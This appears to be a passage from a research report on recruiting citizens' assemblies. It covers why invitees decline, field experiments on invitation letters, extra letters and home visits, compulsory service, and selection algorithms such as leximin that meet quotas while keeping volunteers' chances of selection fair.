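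Daw's *Who's in the Room?* compares the answers that members of both panels gave before deliberating with answers to the same questions in national surveys. Members of the food panel differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions. They were more concerned about the climate and more in favour of government intervention. Members of the climate assembly differed significantly on only 3 of 26. They were keener on involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to act on the climate themselves and were more likely to expect the green transition to create jobs.

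Daw also used principal component analysis to combine the answers into a single score. This method finds the combination of answers that captures the most variation between people, which often amounts to one broad attitude. The score accounted for 42% of the variation in the national survey for the food panel and 35% in the one for the climate assembly. The food panel's scores differed significantly from the public's, but the climate assembly's did not.

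These results suggest that quotas on opinions help, but it is less clear how much, because the climate assembly also paid better and answered different questions. Counts of significant differences are also a crude measure. About one of 26 questions should differ significantly by chance. With a small panel, even fairly large gaps can go undetected, so a panel that differs on 3 of 26 questions may be less like the public than that count suggests.

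The people most sceptical of climate policy were missing from both panels. Daw attributes this to persistent selection bias, which is plausible, but small panels can miss rare views even without bias. If 2% of the public hold some view, a perfectly random panel of 60 has a 30% chance (0.98 to the power of 60) of including nobody who holds it.

### What people who declined told an interviewer

Between November 2014 and February 2016, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined to join one of the three Belgian panels: ten from the G1000, ten from the G100 and fourteen from the climate panel in Luxembourg province. The interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two hours. He continued until new interviews produced no new reasons for declining, and identified six. Most of the refusals he describes fit one or more of these.

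Three reasons for declining came up often. Some people preferred to keep their free time for family or work. A 35-year-old mother of three hardly saw her self-employed husband during the week, so she kept weekends for the family. Some self-employed people saw putting the business first as almost a moral duty, and a modest payment might not have changed their minds. Others had a clash on the day, such as a wedding or a relative in hospital. Some of them were sorry to miss the event, while others admitted that the clash gave them an easy excuse. A third group thought the panel was unlikely to achieve anything. They worried that nobody outside the room would ever hear its conclusions, though they did not insist that its decisions be binding.

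The other reasons were less common. Some people did not feel competent. A construction worker would have given his opinion on a new roundabout but not on the organisation of social security, a G1000 topic. Some disliked groups or feared speaking in public, including a retired man whose audience had once mocked him at a local meeting. Others rejected anything connected with politics. They saw consultation as a trick politicians use to claim popular support, and it made no difference to them that citizens' groups, rather than the government, had organised the G1000 and the G100.

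Several of these reasons could easily be related to opinions on the panel's topic. Someone who thinks politicians manipulate every consultation probably also has views on how much power the state should have. Even scheduling clashes could be related to opinions, because people who work shifts or care for relatives have more of them and may want different things from public policy.

Jacquet's interviews can't show how common each reason is, because he chose interviewees for variety and his "often" means only that a reason came up more than ten times. Eighteen of the 34 had studied beyond secondary school and only three had no more than primary education, so he heard little from people with the least schooling. The ten G1000 interviewees may also have misremembered their reasons, since the event took place in November 2011 and they were explaining a decision they had made at least three years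 earlier.

Of the decliners Jacquet contacted, 56.7% agreed to talk. That is a high rate for people chosen because they had already said no, and he attributes it to letting them pick the time and place. It also suggests that many people who refuse a panel are still willing to share their views with a stranger. Little is known about the other 43%, who likely include people who distrust institutions or dislike talking to strangers.

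### Willing in principle

These refusals seem hard to reconcile with what people say in surveys. *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) found that 83% of a sample of Americans were at least somewhat interested in a hypothetical session where citizens would discuss public issues. The 83% included 27% who were extremely interested, 27% who were quite interested and 29% who were somewhat interested.

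Neblo and colleagues were responding to the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans dislike politics and would take part only to keep corrupt politicians in check. If so, people should lose interest if politics became cleaner. Neblo and colleagues asked 404 people how their interest in getting involved would change if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and if they had more. Only 8% fit the predicted pattern, while 62% would be more interested in cleaner politics and less interested in more corrupt politics. The other 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

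Neblo and colleagues also randomly varied the description of the hypothetical session. An offer of $25 and the presence of a member of Congress each raised interest by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Whether the session lasted an hour or a whole day made no measurable difference. They acknowledge that people may not have pictured what giving up a whole day would involve. This is a serious weakness in a question about willingness, since many of Jacquet's interviewees were short of time.

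In a second study, people in 13 congressional districts received a real invitation to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress. Taking part required an hour at a fixed time, some background reading and four surveys. Of those invited, 65% agreed in principle. Of those then assigned to a session, 34% turned up. These figures imply that about 22% of the people asked (0.65 × 0.34) would have attended a one-hour online session, a much smaller commitment than the six weekends the Good Council required.

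| | Share of people asked |
|---|---|
| At least somewhat interested in a hypothetical session | 83% |
| Agreed in principle to a real online session | 65% |
| Would have turned up, if all who agreed had been assigned | 22% |

The first figure comes from a different sample from the other two, so the table does not follow one group of people. Even so, it shows that far fewer people may spend an hour deliberating than say they favor deliberation.

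The mix of people also changed. In the hypothetical survey, younger people, racial minorities and people on lower incomes were more willing than others, which reverses the usual pattern in voting and party politics. Neblo and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation appeals to people whom ordinary politics puts off. In the second study, lower-income people were again more likely to agree in principle, but there was almost no income difference between those who turned up and everyone who did not. People who felt politically capable were more likely to attend, even among those who had agreed. In Austria, where the commitment was far greater, people in the lowest income quarter registered at well under half the rate of those in the highest.

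Neblo and colleagues distinguish between people who don't want to deliberate, people who agree but don't turn up, and people who attend but don't speak. They treat never having had the chance as a separate obstacle, and cite an earlier finding that 85% of Americans who had not attended a meeting on public issues said nobody had invited them. A lottery invitation removes that obstacle but not the other three, and different people may drop out at each.

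When Neblo and colleagues asked the uninterested minority for their reasons, the four most common were not knowing enough, being too busy, disliking conflict and expecting no binding decision. Jacquet found similar reasons but described them more precisely. Some people who were "too busy" had a wedding to go to, while others would never give a free weekend to politics. Changing the date might persuade the first group but not the second. Dislike of conflict was often a dislike of groups or public speaking, which can keep people away even from a friendly discussion.

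All these American respondents had already agreed to answer surveys, in the first study as volunteers for online questionnaires and in the second as members of a standing survey panel. Neblo and colleagues concede that their measure of willingness is too high if people who stay on such a panel are unusually ready to take part in things. The same problem affects the Austrian and Swedish benchmarks, and it is worst for the people who matter most here, those who decline. In the Good Council's recruitment, 8,576 people did not register. A population register can supply some of their traits, such as age and address, but not their views on wealth, and most of them never answered a question about it.

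## Field experiments on invitations and payment

Jacquet's interviewees could explain why they had declined a panel, but they could not reliably say what would have made them accept. Field experiments can test this directly. Organisers send different versions of an invitation to randomly chosen groups and count the replies, so any difference too large for chance must come from what they varied. Both the number of people who accept and how closely the volunteers resemble everyone else matter, but the existing experiments measure acceptance much better than resemblance.

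### Three letters in Austria

In autumn 2023 the Austrian government held nine one-day assemblies, one in each state, on what the country should learn from the Covid-19 pandemic. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, used the recruitment to test three versions of the invitation letter. The national statistics office wrote to 14,999 people aged 18 to 89, and the researchers randomly assigned which of three texts appeared in a box on the first page of each person's letter.

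| Letter | What it stressed | People invited | Odds of accepting, compared with Ideas (95% interval) | Participants' locus of control, compared with Ideas (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Your ideas and solutions (the usual approach) | 4,998 | – | – |
| Experience | Your experiences and problems | 5,000 | +1% (−17% to +24%) | −0.114 (0.067) |
| Voice | Your perspective, and hearing from people who have had little say | 5,001 | +20% (+1% to +42%) | −0.129 (0.048) |

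The researchers expected the Voice letter to attract the most volunteers because accepting it required the least. Everyone has a perspective, but many people doubt that they have a solution, and some of Jacquet's interviewees had declined for that reason. The Voice letter did attract more volunteers, by about 17% according to the paper. The paper's coefficient implies 20% higher odds, which is nearly the same when few people accept. The paper does not tabulate the acceptance rate for each letter, but if 5% of recipients had accepted the Ideas letter, about 5.9% would have accepted the Voice letter, with a plausible range of 5% to 7%.

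This result is promising but fragile. Each state received about the same number of letters, so the researchers gave more weight to the larger states to get a national estimate. The Voice letter did best in Vienna, the largest state, and seems to have done worse than the Ideas letter in Vorarlberg, one of the smallest. In an appendix table that appears to leave out the weights, the increase is only about 7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The text is also a working paper that is missing some citations and a table.

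At the start of each assembly, participants answered questions about locus of control, or how far they believed they control what happens to them. They rated statements such as "Fate often gets in the way of my plans" on a five-point scale. The 316 participants' sense of control averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the general population, a gap of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.04. Age may explain a little of this, because the survey aimed at people under 60 and older participants scored somewhat higher. Still, people who feel in charge of their lives seem more likely to turn up, and organisers can't set a quota for this trait using census figures because none exist.

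Participants who received the Voice letter scored 0.129 points lower than those who received the Ideas letter, so the Voice letter may have closed about a quarter of the gap. But if the 316 participants were split evenly among the letters, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 0.09, nearly twice the published one, and chance could easily produce a difference this large. The questionnaire also covered only people who attended.

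The Experience letter brought in no more volunteers than the Ideas letter, but it may have attracted different people. Its participants reported more harm from the pandemic to their physical health, mental health and work. Bechtold and colleagues made 14 comparisons of this kind and found three significant differences, when about one would be expected by chance. If the effect is real, a few words in an invitation letter can change how many members of a pandemic panel were badly affected by the pandemic.

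### More volunteers, worse balance

Education made a bigger difference than any of the letters. People with the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving exam that gives access to university, had odds of accepting 2.4 times those of people without it. The researchers report that the Voice letter discouraged people without the Matura, the group they had expected it to encourage most.

Their figures do not really show this. The calculation appears to compare people without the Matura who got the Voice letter with everyone who got the Ideas letter, including people with the Matura. That would produce a negative number even if both letters worked equally well. A rough correction suggests that the Voice letter raised acceptance by around 10% among people without the Matura and 25% among people with it. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but if they are about right, the letter enlarged the pool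 and made it slightly more educated.

The invented town from earlier, where half the adults have a degree, shows how this can happen. The first row below is the original recruitment. In the second, a more attractive letter raises acceptance among both graduates and non-graduates, but more among graduates. In the third, the organisers keep the original letter and send more copies to non-graduates.

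| | Letters to graduates / others | Acceptance among graduates / others | Pool | Overall acceptance rate | Graduates' share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recruitment | 5,000 / 5,000 | 6% / 2% | 400 | 4.0% | 75% |
| More attractive letter | 5,000 / 5,000 | 9% / 2.4% | 570 | 5.7% | 79% |
| More letters to non-graduates | 2,500 / 7,500 | 6% / 2% | 300 | 3.0% | 50% |

An organiser who looked only at the acceptance rate would choose the second approach, even though it produces the most lopsided pool. That approach still helps, because it adds 20 non-graduates whom organisers can use to fill their quota. The third approach balances the pool but lowers the acceptance rate, and the non-graduates who volunteer may be just as unrepresentative of non-graduates as before.

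### Invitations to smaller tasks

Two other trials varied the wording of invitations to tasks that took much less time. In 2021 Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian parliament, held two telephone town halls, hour-long calls in which constituents could listen and ask questions. For *A randomized field trial on motives for consulting with elected officials*, Minozzi, Neblo and Leigh (2026) randomly assigned about 30,000 phone numbers to one of three recorded messages before the first event, and about 40,000 before the second. One message presented the call as a chance for constituents to explain their reasoning to Leigh, another presented it as a chance to hear him explain his, and the third gave no reason for joining.

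Both reasons slightly lowered acceptance at the first event, although the researchers had expected them to raise it, and the offer to explain Leigh's reasoning lowered it again at the second. At both events, however, voters aged 18 to 24 accepted more often when the message sought their views than when it gave no reason. Minozzi and colleagues suggest that people may assume a vague invitation is for the kind of event they would prefer, or that a stated reason may sound insincere. Overall acceptance fell from 12% in May to 4% in July, a much larger change than any effect of the wording, but the list of numbers had also changed.

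In The Hague, the city government let the residents of one neighbourhood vote online on how to spend 30,000 euros. Van den Berg, Giest and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusivity in Online Platforms*, tested two letters on all 6,066 adults there. One used city staff's draft text. The other emphasised that many neighbours were already taking part, a tactic that had worked in campaigns for recycling and energy saving. Turnout was lower among those who got the second letter, at 22.1% compared with 25.8% for the city's text. Their odds of voting were 18% lower, with a 95% interval of 8% to 27%.

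Most of the loss came from people aged 60 to 75. With the city's text, voting rose with age to a peak around 65, while with the other letter it varied less by age. The less successful letter may therefore have made the mix of ages more balanced, but only by discouraging older people, since it did not attract more young ones. The researchers assigned the letters by odd and even house numbers, which is not strictly random, although the two groups were very similar in age and gender. The message about neighbours also replaced the city's slogan on the envelope, and van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that people may have missed a mention of the 30,000 euros.

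None of these trials involved a commitment of several days. The Austrian trial comes closest because it recruited for real lottery panels, but those met for a single day. Wording may matter less for longer panels, because a letter that reassures people who feel unqualified doesn't help those who work on Saturdays. Accepting Leigh's invitation only meant picking up the phone, and people who did so stayed for an average of nine minutes in May and seven in July. Voting in The Hague required a visit to a website. These two trials can't predict acceptance for a four-weekend panel, but they show that a sensible-sounding message can backfire.

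### No trial of pay

newDemocracy's *Financial Compensation for Citizens in Mini-Publics* (2020) describes serving on a panel as democratic work and argues for paying people to do it. That is an argument about fairness, and it may be right even if pay has no effect on who accepts. On that effect, there appears to be no published trial that randomly varied the pay for a lottery panel.

The closest evidence on payment comes from laboratory research. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments* reports that advertising $15 instead of $5 made no detectable difference to how many of 1,734 people took part. A second study tested payments of up to $100 and found only marginal evidence of an effect. But a laboratory session disrupts people's lives far less than a panel does, so these results are weak evidence of what 1,200 euros a weekend would do. *Participating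 for what and how?* proposes a survey experiment in five countries that varies the pay, length, topic and other features of a hypothetical panel. Such surveys measure what people say they would do, and Neblo and colleagues found a large gap between who said they would take part and who turned up.

SCRIPTS's *"Bürgerräte" and the liberal script* describes a German field experiment with 435 members of citizens' assemblies and a control group of 2,748 other constituents. One of its two research questions was which strategies would make people more likely to take part, but its core findings cover only the effects of taking part.

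A trial comparing different rates of pay would be feasible. If 5% of people accept at the usual rate, organisers would need to send about 8,000 letters at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. National assemblies already send more letters than that. Testing whether pay changes the mix of volunteers is harder, because the comparison includes only people who volunteer. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in non-graduates' share of volunteers, organisers would need nearly 1,400 volunteers at each rate, which would take about 27,500 letters per rate.

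### Extra letters, home visits and practical help

Organisers have adopted other remedies without trials. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits panels in Britain, sends 80% of its letters to addresses across the whole area and the other 20% only to the most deprived 30% of neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods contain 30% of addresses, they get 44% of the letters, and an address there is 1.8 times as likely to receive one as an address elsewhere. Climate Assembly UK likewise sent 6,000 extra letters to low-income postcodes.

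Gill and Lord, in *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, checked the results for a 2021 assembly on British democracy. The foundation sent 20,000 letters and got 344 volunteers (1.7%), of whom 33% lived in the most deprived neighbourhoods. This implies acceptance rates of about 1.3% there and 2.1% elsewhere. Without the extra letters to those neighbourhoods, only about 21% of volunteers would have lived there, and the overall acceptance rate would have been slightly higher.

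The extra letters balanced the pool by neighbourhood but not by education. More than half of the volunteers from deprived neighbourhoods had qualifications above A-level, the exams British pupils take at 18, compared with 27% of adults in England and Wales at the 2011 census. People with the lowest qualifications or none were less than a third as common in the pool as a whole as in the population. The census figures were ten years old, so they probably exaggerate the gap, but not by enough to explain it. Gill and Lord conclude that a quota based on neighbourhood can't replace one based on education.

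Sending extra letters also means that people no longer have an equal chance of being invited, which is the only kind of equality organisers can come close to achieving. According to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), the organisers of Germany's nutrition assembly wanted every resident to have an equal chance of being invited, even though they could write to people in at most 80 municipalities.

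Es geht LOS, a German group that organises panels, uses home visits to try to change people's answers, according to Democracy Technologies' *Achieving diversity in citizens assemblies*. To fill 100 seats, the group draws 100 people and writes to them, then visits those who do not reply and asks what they would need to take part. It draws a replacement for anyone who still says no. At the door, people often say they thought the letter was fake or that they had nothing to contribute.

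Linus Strothman, who developed the home-visit method, says in Strothman and Durrant's *Putting faith in randomness and personal contact* (2022) that visits almost double the response rate. He adds that this is not enough if organisers are "still only getting the same type of people". In one German constituency, the group compared a panel it recruited through home visits with one chosen by letter and quotas. In the quota panel, 96% of members had voted in the last federal election. For the home-visit panel, Strothman and Durrant give 70% and Democracy Technologies gives 77%, and both describe their figure as close to actual turnout.

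This is the best sign that any remedy can reduce a skew that demographic quotas miss. But it comes from a single comparison by the method's own advocates. They do not give the size of either panel, and a small panel's turnout can differ a lot by chance. The visitor may also influence who agrees, and persistence can turn into pressure. In *Exactly you are important*, a visitor called Rick describes the work as a tightrope walk between finding out what is stopping someone and pushing them.

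Even less evidence supports offering practical help. Es geht LOS pays for the care of children and relatives, provides translators and talks to employers, but Strothman finds that parents are often reluctant to accept childcare. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) reports that a European Union research project recommends childcare, transport and digital training, and has tried new designs in pilot assemblies. It gives no figures for the effect on acceptance. The Good Council offered interpreters, childcare and high pay together, so we can't tell from its acceptance rate which of them helped. Haselmayer thinks public authorities would struggle to justify paying as much. Tailored invitations would be much cheaper, and the trials in Austria and Australia give them some support, since young and old people responded differently to the same wording.

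### Compulsory service

Governments could also require people to serve, as they do with juries. In *Delanoi* (2019), an interview on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, the political scientist Gil Delannoi says that sortition is a duty when service is compulsory and a right when it is voluntary. The journalist Mark Rice-Oxley left a citizens' assembly so encouraged that he suggested making everyone do "a stint or two", according to Equality by Lot's *Mark Rice-Oxley* (2020). A reader replied that this was an argument about civic duty, not representation, because Rice-Oxley thought the volunteers he had met already reflected their community well.

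The argument from representation is stronger. In the earlier example, 60% of volunteers but only 40% of everyone else held a view, which gave an error of 19 percentage points at the Dutch acceptance rate. If a law got 80% of people to serve, the error would fall to four points. Organisers would then need quotas much less, so they could give everyone a nearly equal chance of a seat. For this reason, Jakobi presents obligation and stratification as a trade-off in a philosophy dissertation on rule by lottery. A legal duty would also help people whose employers would otherwise refuse them time off.

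The main objection to compulsory service is the burden. A court needs a jury to try someone, but a government can get advice in other ways, so it is harder to justify forcing a carer or a self-employed builder to give up 15 or 25 days. A fair law would have to excuse some people, which would bring back some self-selection. If the penalty were a fine, richer people could pay it to avoid serving. Unwilling members might also sit in silence or resent the task, and a panel that resembles the public is of little use if half of it does not join the discussion. Companies and international bodies cannot compel anyone to serve, so an AI developer that wants to consult the public could not use this remedy.

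A milder law would require people only to attend a selection meeting, where they would hear about the task before deciding whether to volunteer. Only about 5% of the people who came to British Columbia's selection meetings declined, but all of them had already registered interest, so many more would decline if everyone had to come. The organisers could still ask those who declined for their opinions before they went home, and find out how they differ from the people who stay.

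## Selection algorithms that meet quotas and keep chances fair

As long as service is voluntary, organisers have to correct a skewed pool in the second draw. Suppose 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates volunteer for 20 seats, in a population that is 40% graduate. A panel that matches the population needs 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates. The organisers can draw 8 names from a hat of graduates and 12 from a hat of non-graduates. Each graduate then has a chance of 8 / 70 = 11.4%, and each non-graduate has a chance of 12 / 30 = 40%. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a 20% chance, but the panel would have about 14 graduates.

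When quotas cover only one trait, any method that meets them and treats people with the same trait alike gives the same two chances of selection, one for each group. But organisers usually set quotas on several traits. Many different lotteries can then meet the quotas, and some spread the chances much more evenly than others.

### Several quotas at once

Drawing from a separate hat for each combination of traits stops working when there are many combinations. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and ten regions make 240, and on a 40-seat panel most of these would be due only a fraction of a seat. Organisers therefore set a separate quota for each trait, without fixing how many of the women, say, are young or have degrees. Each person counts towards several quotas, so giving a seat to a young woman changes who can fill the remaining seats.

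Flanigan and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of five people and a panel of three. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel must have two young people, one old person and at least one person of each gender. Five of the ten possible panels meet these quotas. Bob can sit with any two of the young people, but Ella can only sit on a panel with Dan, because otherwise all three members would be women.

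A real pool has too many possible panels to list. With 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, the number has 140 digits, as Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) point out in *Mini-Public Selection*. Even checking whether any panel meets the quotas is "NP-hard", which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. Real pools are much easier than the worst case, and standard optimisation software can handle them. But each extra quota rules out more panels, and with enough quotas, no panel meets them all.

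### Filling the seats one by one

Before 2021, all the selection algorithms that Flanigan and colleagues found in use filled the panel one person at a time. They describe one in detail, which the Sortition Foundation used and which they call Legacy. Before each pick, it works out how urgently the panel needs each trait:

need = (seats still missing from the lower quota) / (volunteers with the trait still in the pool)

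The algorithm takes the trait with the greatest need and randomly picks one of the remaining volunteers who have it. Once a trait reaches its upper quota, the algorithm removes everyone else with that trait from the pool. If it runs out of people or the finished panel breaks a quota, it starts again.

Picking people one at a time usually produces a panel that meets the quotas, but each volunteer's chance of selection is a by-product of the rule for picking the next person. In an invented example, a 200-seat panel needs at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. The pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Organisers could give everyone a 10% chance by drawing 100 women and 100 men at random, and the panel would always meet the quotas.

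Legacy starts with the liberals, because there is one fewer of them than of women or men, and picks a liberal woman. The quota for men is then the most urgent, so it picks a conservative man. It alternates between liberal women and conservative men for the first 198 seats. The conservative woman can only get one of the last two seats. Her chance is at most 0.2%, and it can be zero, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties.

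### Raising the lowest chance first

Flanigan and colleagues reversed the procedure with an algorithm that sets each panel's probability before drawing one. Its input, which they call an instance, is the pool, the quotas and the number of seats. A lottery for that instance assigns a probability to each valid panel, and these probabilities add up to 1. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that person.

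To choose among the possible lotteries, the algorithm uses a rule called leximin. It prefers the lottery in which the unluckiest volunteer has the best chance. If several lotteries tie on that, it prefers the one with the highest second-lowest chance, then the highest third-lowest, and so on. In the five-person pool, the two algorithms give these chances:

| Volunteer | Valid panels that include them | Legacy | Leximin |
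|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, young woman | 3 of 5 | 58% | 67% |
| Ciara, young woman | 3 of 5 | 58% | 67% |
| Dan, young man | 4 of 5 | 83% | 67% |
| Bob, old man | 3 of 5 | 67% | 50% |
| Ella, old woman | 2 of 5 | 33% | 50% |

(The paper's supplement lists Dan's chance under Legacy as 1/2, but the terms it adds sum to 5/6.) Bob and Ella compete for the only seat for an old person, so their chances must add up to 100%, and the lower of the two can't exceed 50%. The three young people share two seats, so the best leximin can do for them is 67% each.

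The software can't examine every possible panel in a real pool, but it doesn't need to. Flanigan and colleagues prove that at least one of the fairest possible lotteries uses at most one more panel than there are volunteers, so a pool of 1,727 people needs no more than 1,728 panels. Finding the right panels is difficult, and the software does it by adding one panel at a time.

Suppose the software begins with a panel of Alice, Bob and Ciara from the five-person pool. Dan and Ella have no chance of a seat yet, so the software gives them extra weight and looks for the valid panel with the greatest total weight, which might be Ciara, Dan and Ella. The fairest lottery over these two panels is a coin toss, which guarantees Ciara a seat and gives everyone else a 50% chance.

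The software then recalculates the weights and searches again. If no valid panel, including those it hasn't yet found, would raise the lowest chance, that chance is provably as high as it can be. The software has now reached that point for Bob and Ella, so it fixes their chances at 50% and repeats the process for the other three. After adding a few more panels, it can give Alice, Ciara and Dan 67% each. Finally, it draws a panel at random from the finished lottery.

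Working out the lottery in advance also lets organisers hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers rounded the probabilities to get a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, and someone on 47 of them had a 4.7% chance of being selected.

Suspicion about a draw can damage an assembly. In 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, Flanigan and colleagues recount. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations used this to question whether it was biased. A public draw lets anyone check the last step of the selection, though it would not stop someone from tampering with the invitations.

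### Ten real pools

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ten pools from six organisations in Europe and North America. They ran Legacy 10,000 times on each pool and counted how often each volunteer got a seat. Leximin's chances did not need estimating, because the algorithm calculates them exactly. Five of the ten pools show the range:

| Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance | Lowest chance under Legacy | Lowest chance under leximin |
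|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the largest pool, leximin raised the unluckiest volunteer's chance of selection from at most 1 in about 3,000 to about 1 in 38. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the equal chance (the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers), with a median of 49%. The improvement was smallest in the pool of 70 volunteers, where the quotas were loose.

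In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under Legacy than anyone had under leximin. The lowest chances went to people whose traits were all common among volunteers, such as an older graduate from a city, who might belong to three overrepresented groups at once. Such people would probably have had poor odds whoever else had volunteered, so Legacy may have been shutting out a particular kind of person.

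Leximin took between one second and 67 minutes to run on a laptop. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, whose co-director Brett Hennig co-wrote the paper, had used it for more than 40 panels. The Good Council later used it too.

The remaining inequality comes from the quotas. If the lowest chance of selection in a pool is 2.6% under leximin, no other method can give everyone in that pool more than 2.6% under the same quotas. Organisers who want more equal chances have to loosen the quotas or recruit a less skewed pool.

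### Volunteers, or everyone invited?

So far, fairness has meant equal chances among volunteers. By that standard, the quotas in the opening example look unfair to graduates, but they look different if we compare chances among everyone who got a letter. Suppose the organisers sent 2,000 letters at random, about 800 to graduates and 1,200 to non-graduates.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
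| Letters | 800 | 1,200 |
| Volunteers | 70 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.75% | 2.5% |
| **Plain lottery:** chance for a volunteer | 20% | 20% |
| Chance for someone invited | 1.75% | 0.5% |
| **Quotas:** chance for a volunteer | 11.4% | 40% |
| Chance for someone invited | 1% | 1% |

The plain lottery gives every volunteer the same chance of selection, but an invited graduate is three and a half times as likely to end up on the panel as an invited non-graduate. The quotas remove that gap by giving non-graduate volunteers a higher chance of selection than graduate volunteers.

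Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, tried to achieve this kind of equality for every combination of traits. A person reaches the panel by being invited, accepting and then being drawn. If *r* of the *n* people in the population get a letter, a person who accepts with probability *q* and then has a chance *s* of being drawn reaches the panel with probability

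(*r* / *n*) × *q* × *s*

Since *r* / *n* is the same for everyone, the result is equal if *s* is proportional to 1 / *q*. Someone half as likely to volunteer should be twice as likely to get a seat after volunteering. To fill *k* seats, the method gives each volunteer the chance

*s* = *k* × (1 / *q*) / (the sum of 1 / *q* over the whole pool)

In the example, the weight 1 / *q* is 11.4 for a graduate and 40 for a non-graduate, and the weights in the pool add up to 70 × 11.4 + 30 × 40 = 2,000. Multiplying each weight by 20 / 2,000 gives chances of 11.4% and 40%, the same as under the quotas. With several traits the two methods can differ, because separate quotas for age and education don't adjust for how rarely young people without degrees volunteer.

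The method requires *q* for every volunteer, which nobody can observe. Organisers know the traits of the people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues fill this gap with the overall acceptance rate and a survey of the general population that shows how common each combination of traits is. They assume that acceptance depends only on the recorded traits and that each trait gives people an independent reason to decline. A person's *q* is then a baseline probability multiplied by one factor for each trait.

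These are strong assumptions. The method gives two people with identical recorded traits the same *q*, even if one cares much more about politics than the other. Reasons for declining may also interact. A young parent, for example, may have less time than either youth or parenthood alone would predict. The mathematical guarantee also requires that everybody has some chance of accepting and that the organisers send enough letters to bring in volunteers of every kind.

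Flanigan and colleagues tested the method on data from Climate Assembly UK, which sent 30,000 letters that reached an estimated 60,000 eligible people. The average *q* among the 1,715 volunteers in the analysis was 2.9%. The volunteer with the lowest estimate, 0.78%, had a roughly 24% chance of getting one of the 110 seats, compared with an average of 6.4% across all volunteers. For each trait in the analysis, the expected number of seats was within one of its proportional share. The actual number in a single draw could be up to five seats off, which is more than organisers usually allow.

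The researchers left the quota for concern about climate change out of this analysis because only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned, too few to fill the six or seven seats meant for people with that view. They also assumed that every household was equally likely to have got a letter, although the organisers deliberately sent extra letters to low-income postcodes. The estimates of *q* can account for some of this difference, but only as far as the recorded traits reflect income.

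To check chances across the whole population, the researchers simulated 60 million people by copying survey respondents. Their method gave everyone a nearly equal chance of reaching the panel, while the older algorithm gave some people less than half of an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. But the simulation assumed the estimated values of *q* were correct, so it shows only that the weighting works if they are.

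A year later, several of the same researchers decided against this approach for practical use. In the 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues argue that a volunteer's chance shouldn't depend on an imprecise machine-learning prediction, which could be biased against some groups and would be hard to explain to the public. Leximin needs no such predictions because it considers only the people already in the pool.

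This choice has a drawback. The volunteers whom leximin helps most tend to have traits that are common in the pool, and such people probably accept invitations more often than average. If someone is twice as likely as average to accept but has half the average chance of a seat once in the pool, the two cancel out, and that person has an average chance among everyone invited. The median lowest chance under leximin is about half of what each volunteer would have if all chances were equal, so some of the inequality that remains in the pool may bring the chances of everyone invited closer together.

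This defence does not work for Legacy. In the median pool, the volunteer least likely to be selected had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To make up for that, people like that volunteer would have to accept more than a hundred times as often as average, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of people accept.

Which comparison matters more depends on why people decline. If a non-graduate declines because of weekend shifts, it seems reasonable to count that as bad luck and give more weight to the non-graduates who can come. If people decline because they would rather do something else, they have given up their claim to a seat, and a graduate who volunteered could fairly object that someone else's chance is more than three times as high. Jacquet's interviews include both kinds of refusal. Neither method helps people who would never accept, because their chance is zero however the organisers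 weight the pool.

### When organisers must choose towns first

The calculation for everyone invited assumed that all residents were equally likely to get a letter. Equal chances are harder to arrange in Germany, where municipalities hold the address registers and organisers can deal with only a limited number of municipalities.

The textbook solution is to make a town's chance of being drawn proportional to its population and send the same number of letters to each town drawn. Suppose a country has 10 million people, and the organisers can write to 100 people in each of 80 towns. A town of 50,000 has a 40% chance of being drawn, and each resident then has a 0.2% chance of getting a letter, or 0.08% overall. For a town of 5,000, those chances are 4% and 2%, which also gives each resident a 0.08% chance overall.

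This method does not work for very large or very small places. The same formula would give a city of 2 million a 1,600% chance of being drawn, so the organisers have to include it every time and send it 1,600 letters. In a village of 500, 100 letters would reach a fifth of the residents, far above the 2% cap that the organisers of the 2019 German assembly set. If they send fewer letters to small places, they have to draw those places more often to keep the chances equal, and those places then fill more of the 80 slots for towns.

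In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, Gölz, Maly and three co-authors develop several algorithms that limit the number of municipalities drawn while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation before the draw. The invitations are still less varied than in a nationwide draw, because many residents of each drawn town get letters and most similar towns get none. A panel's rural members may therefore all come from a handful of places.

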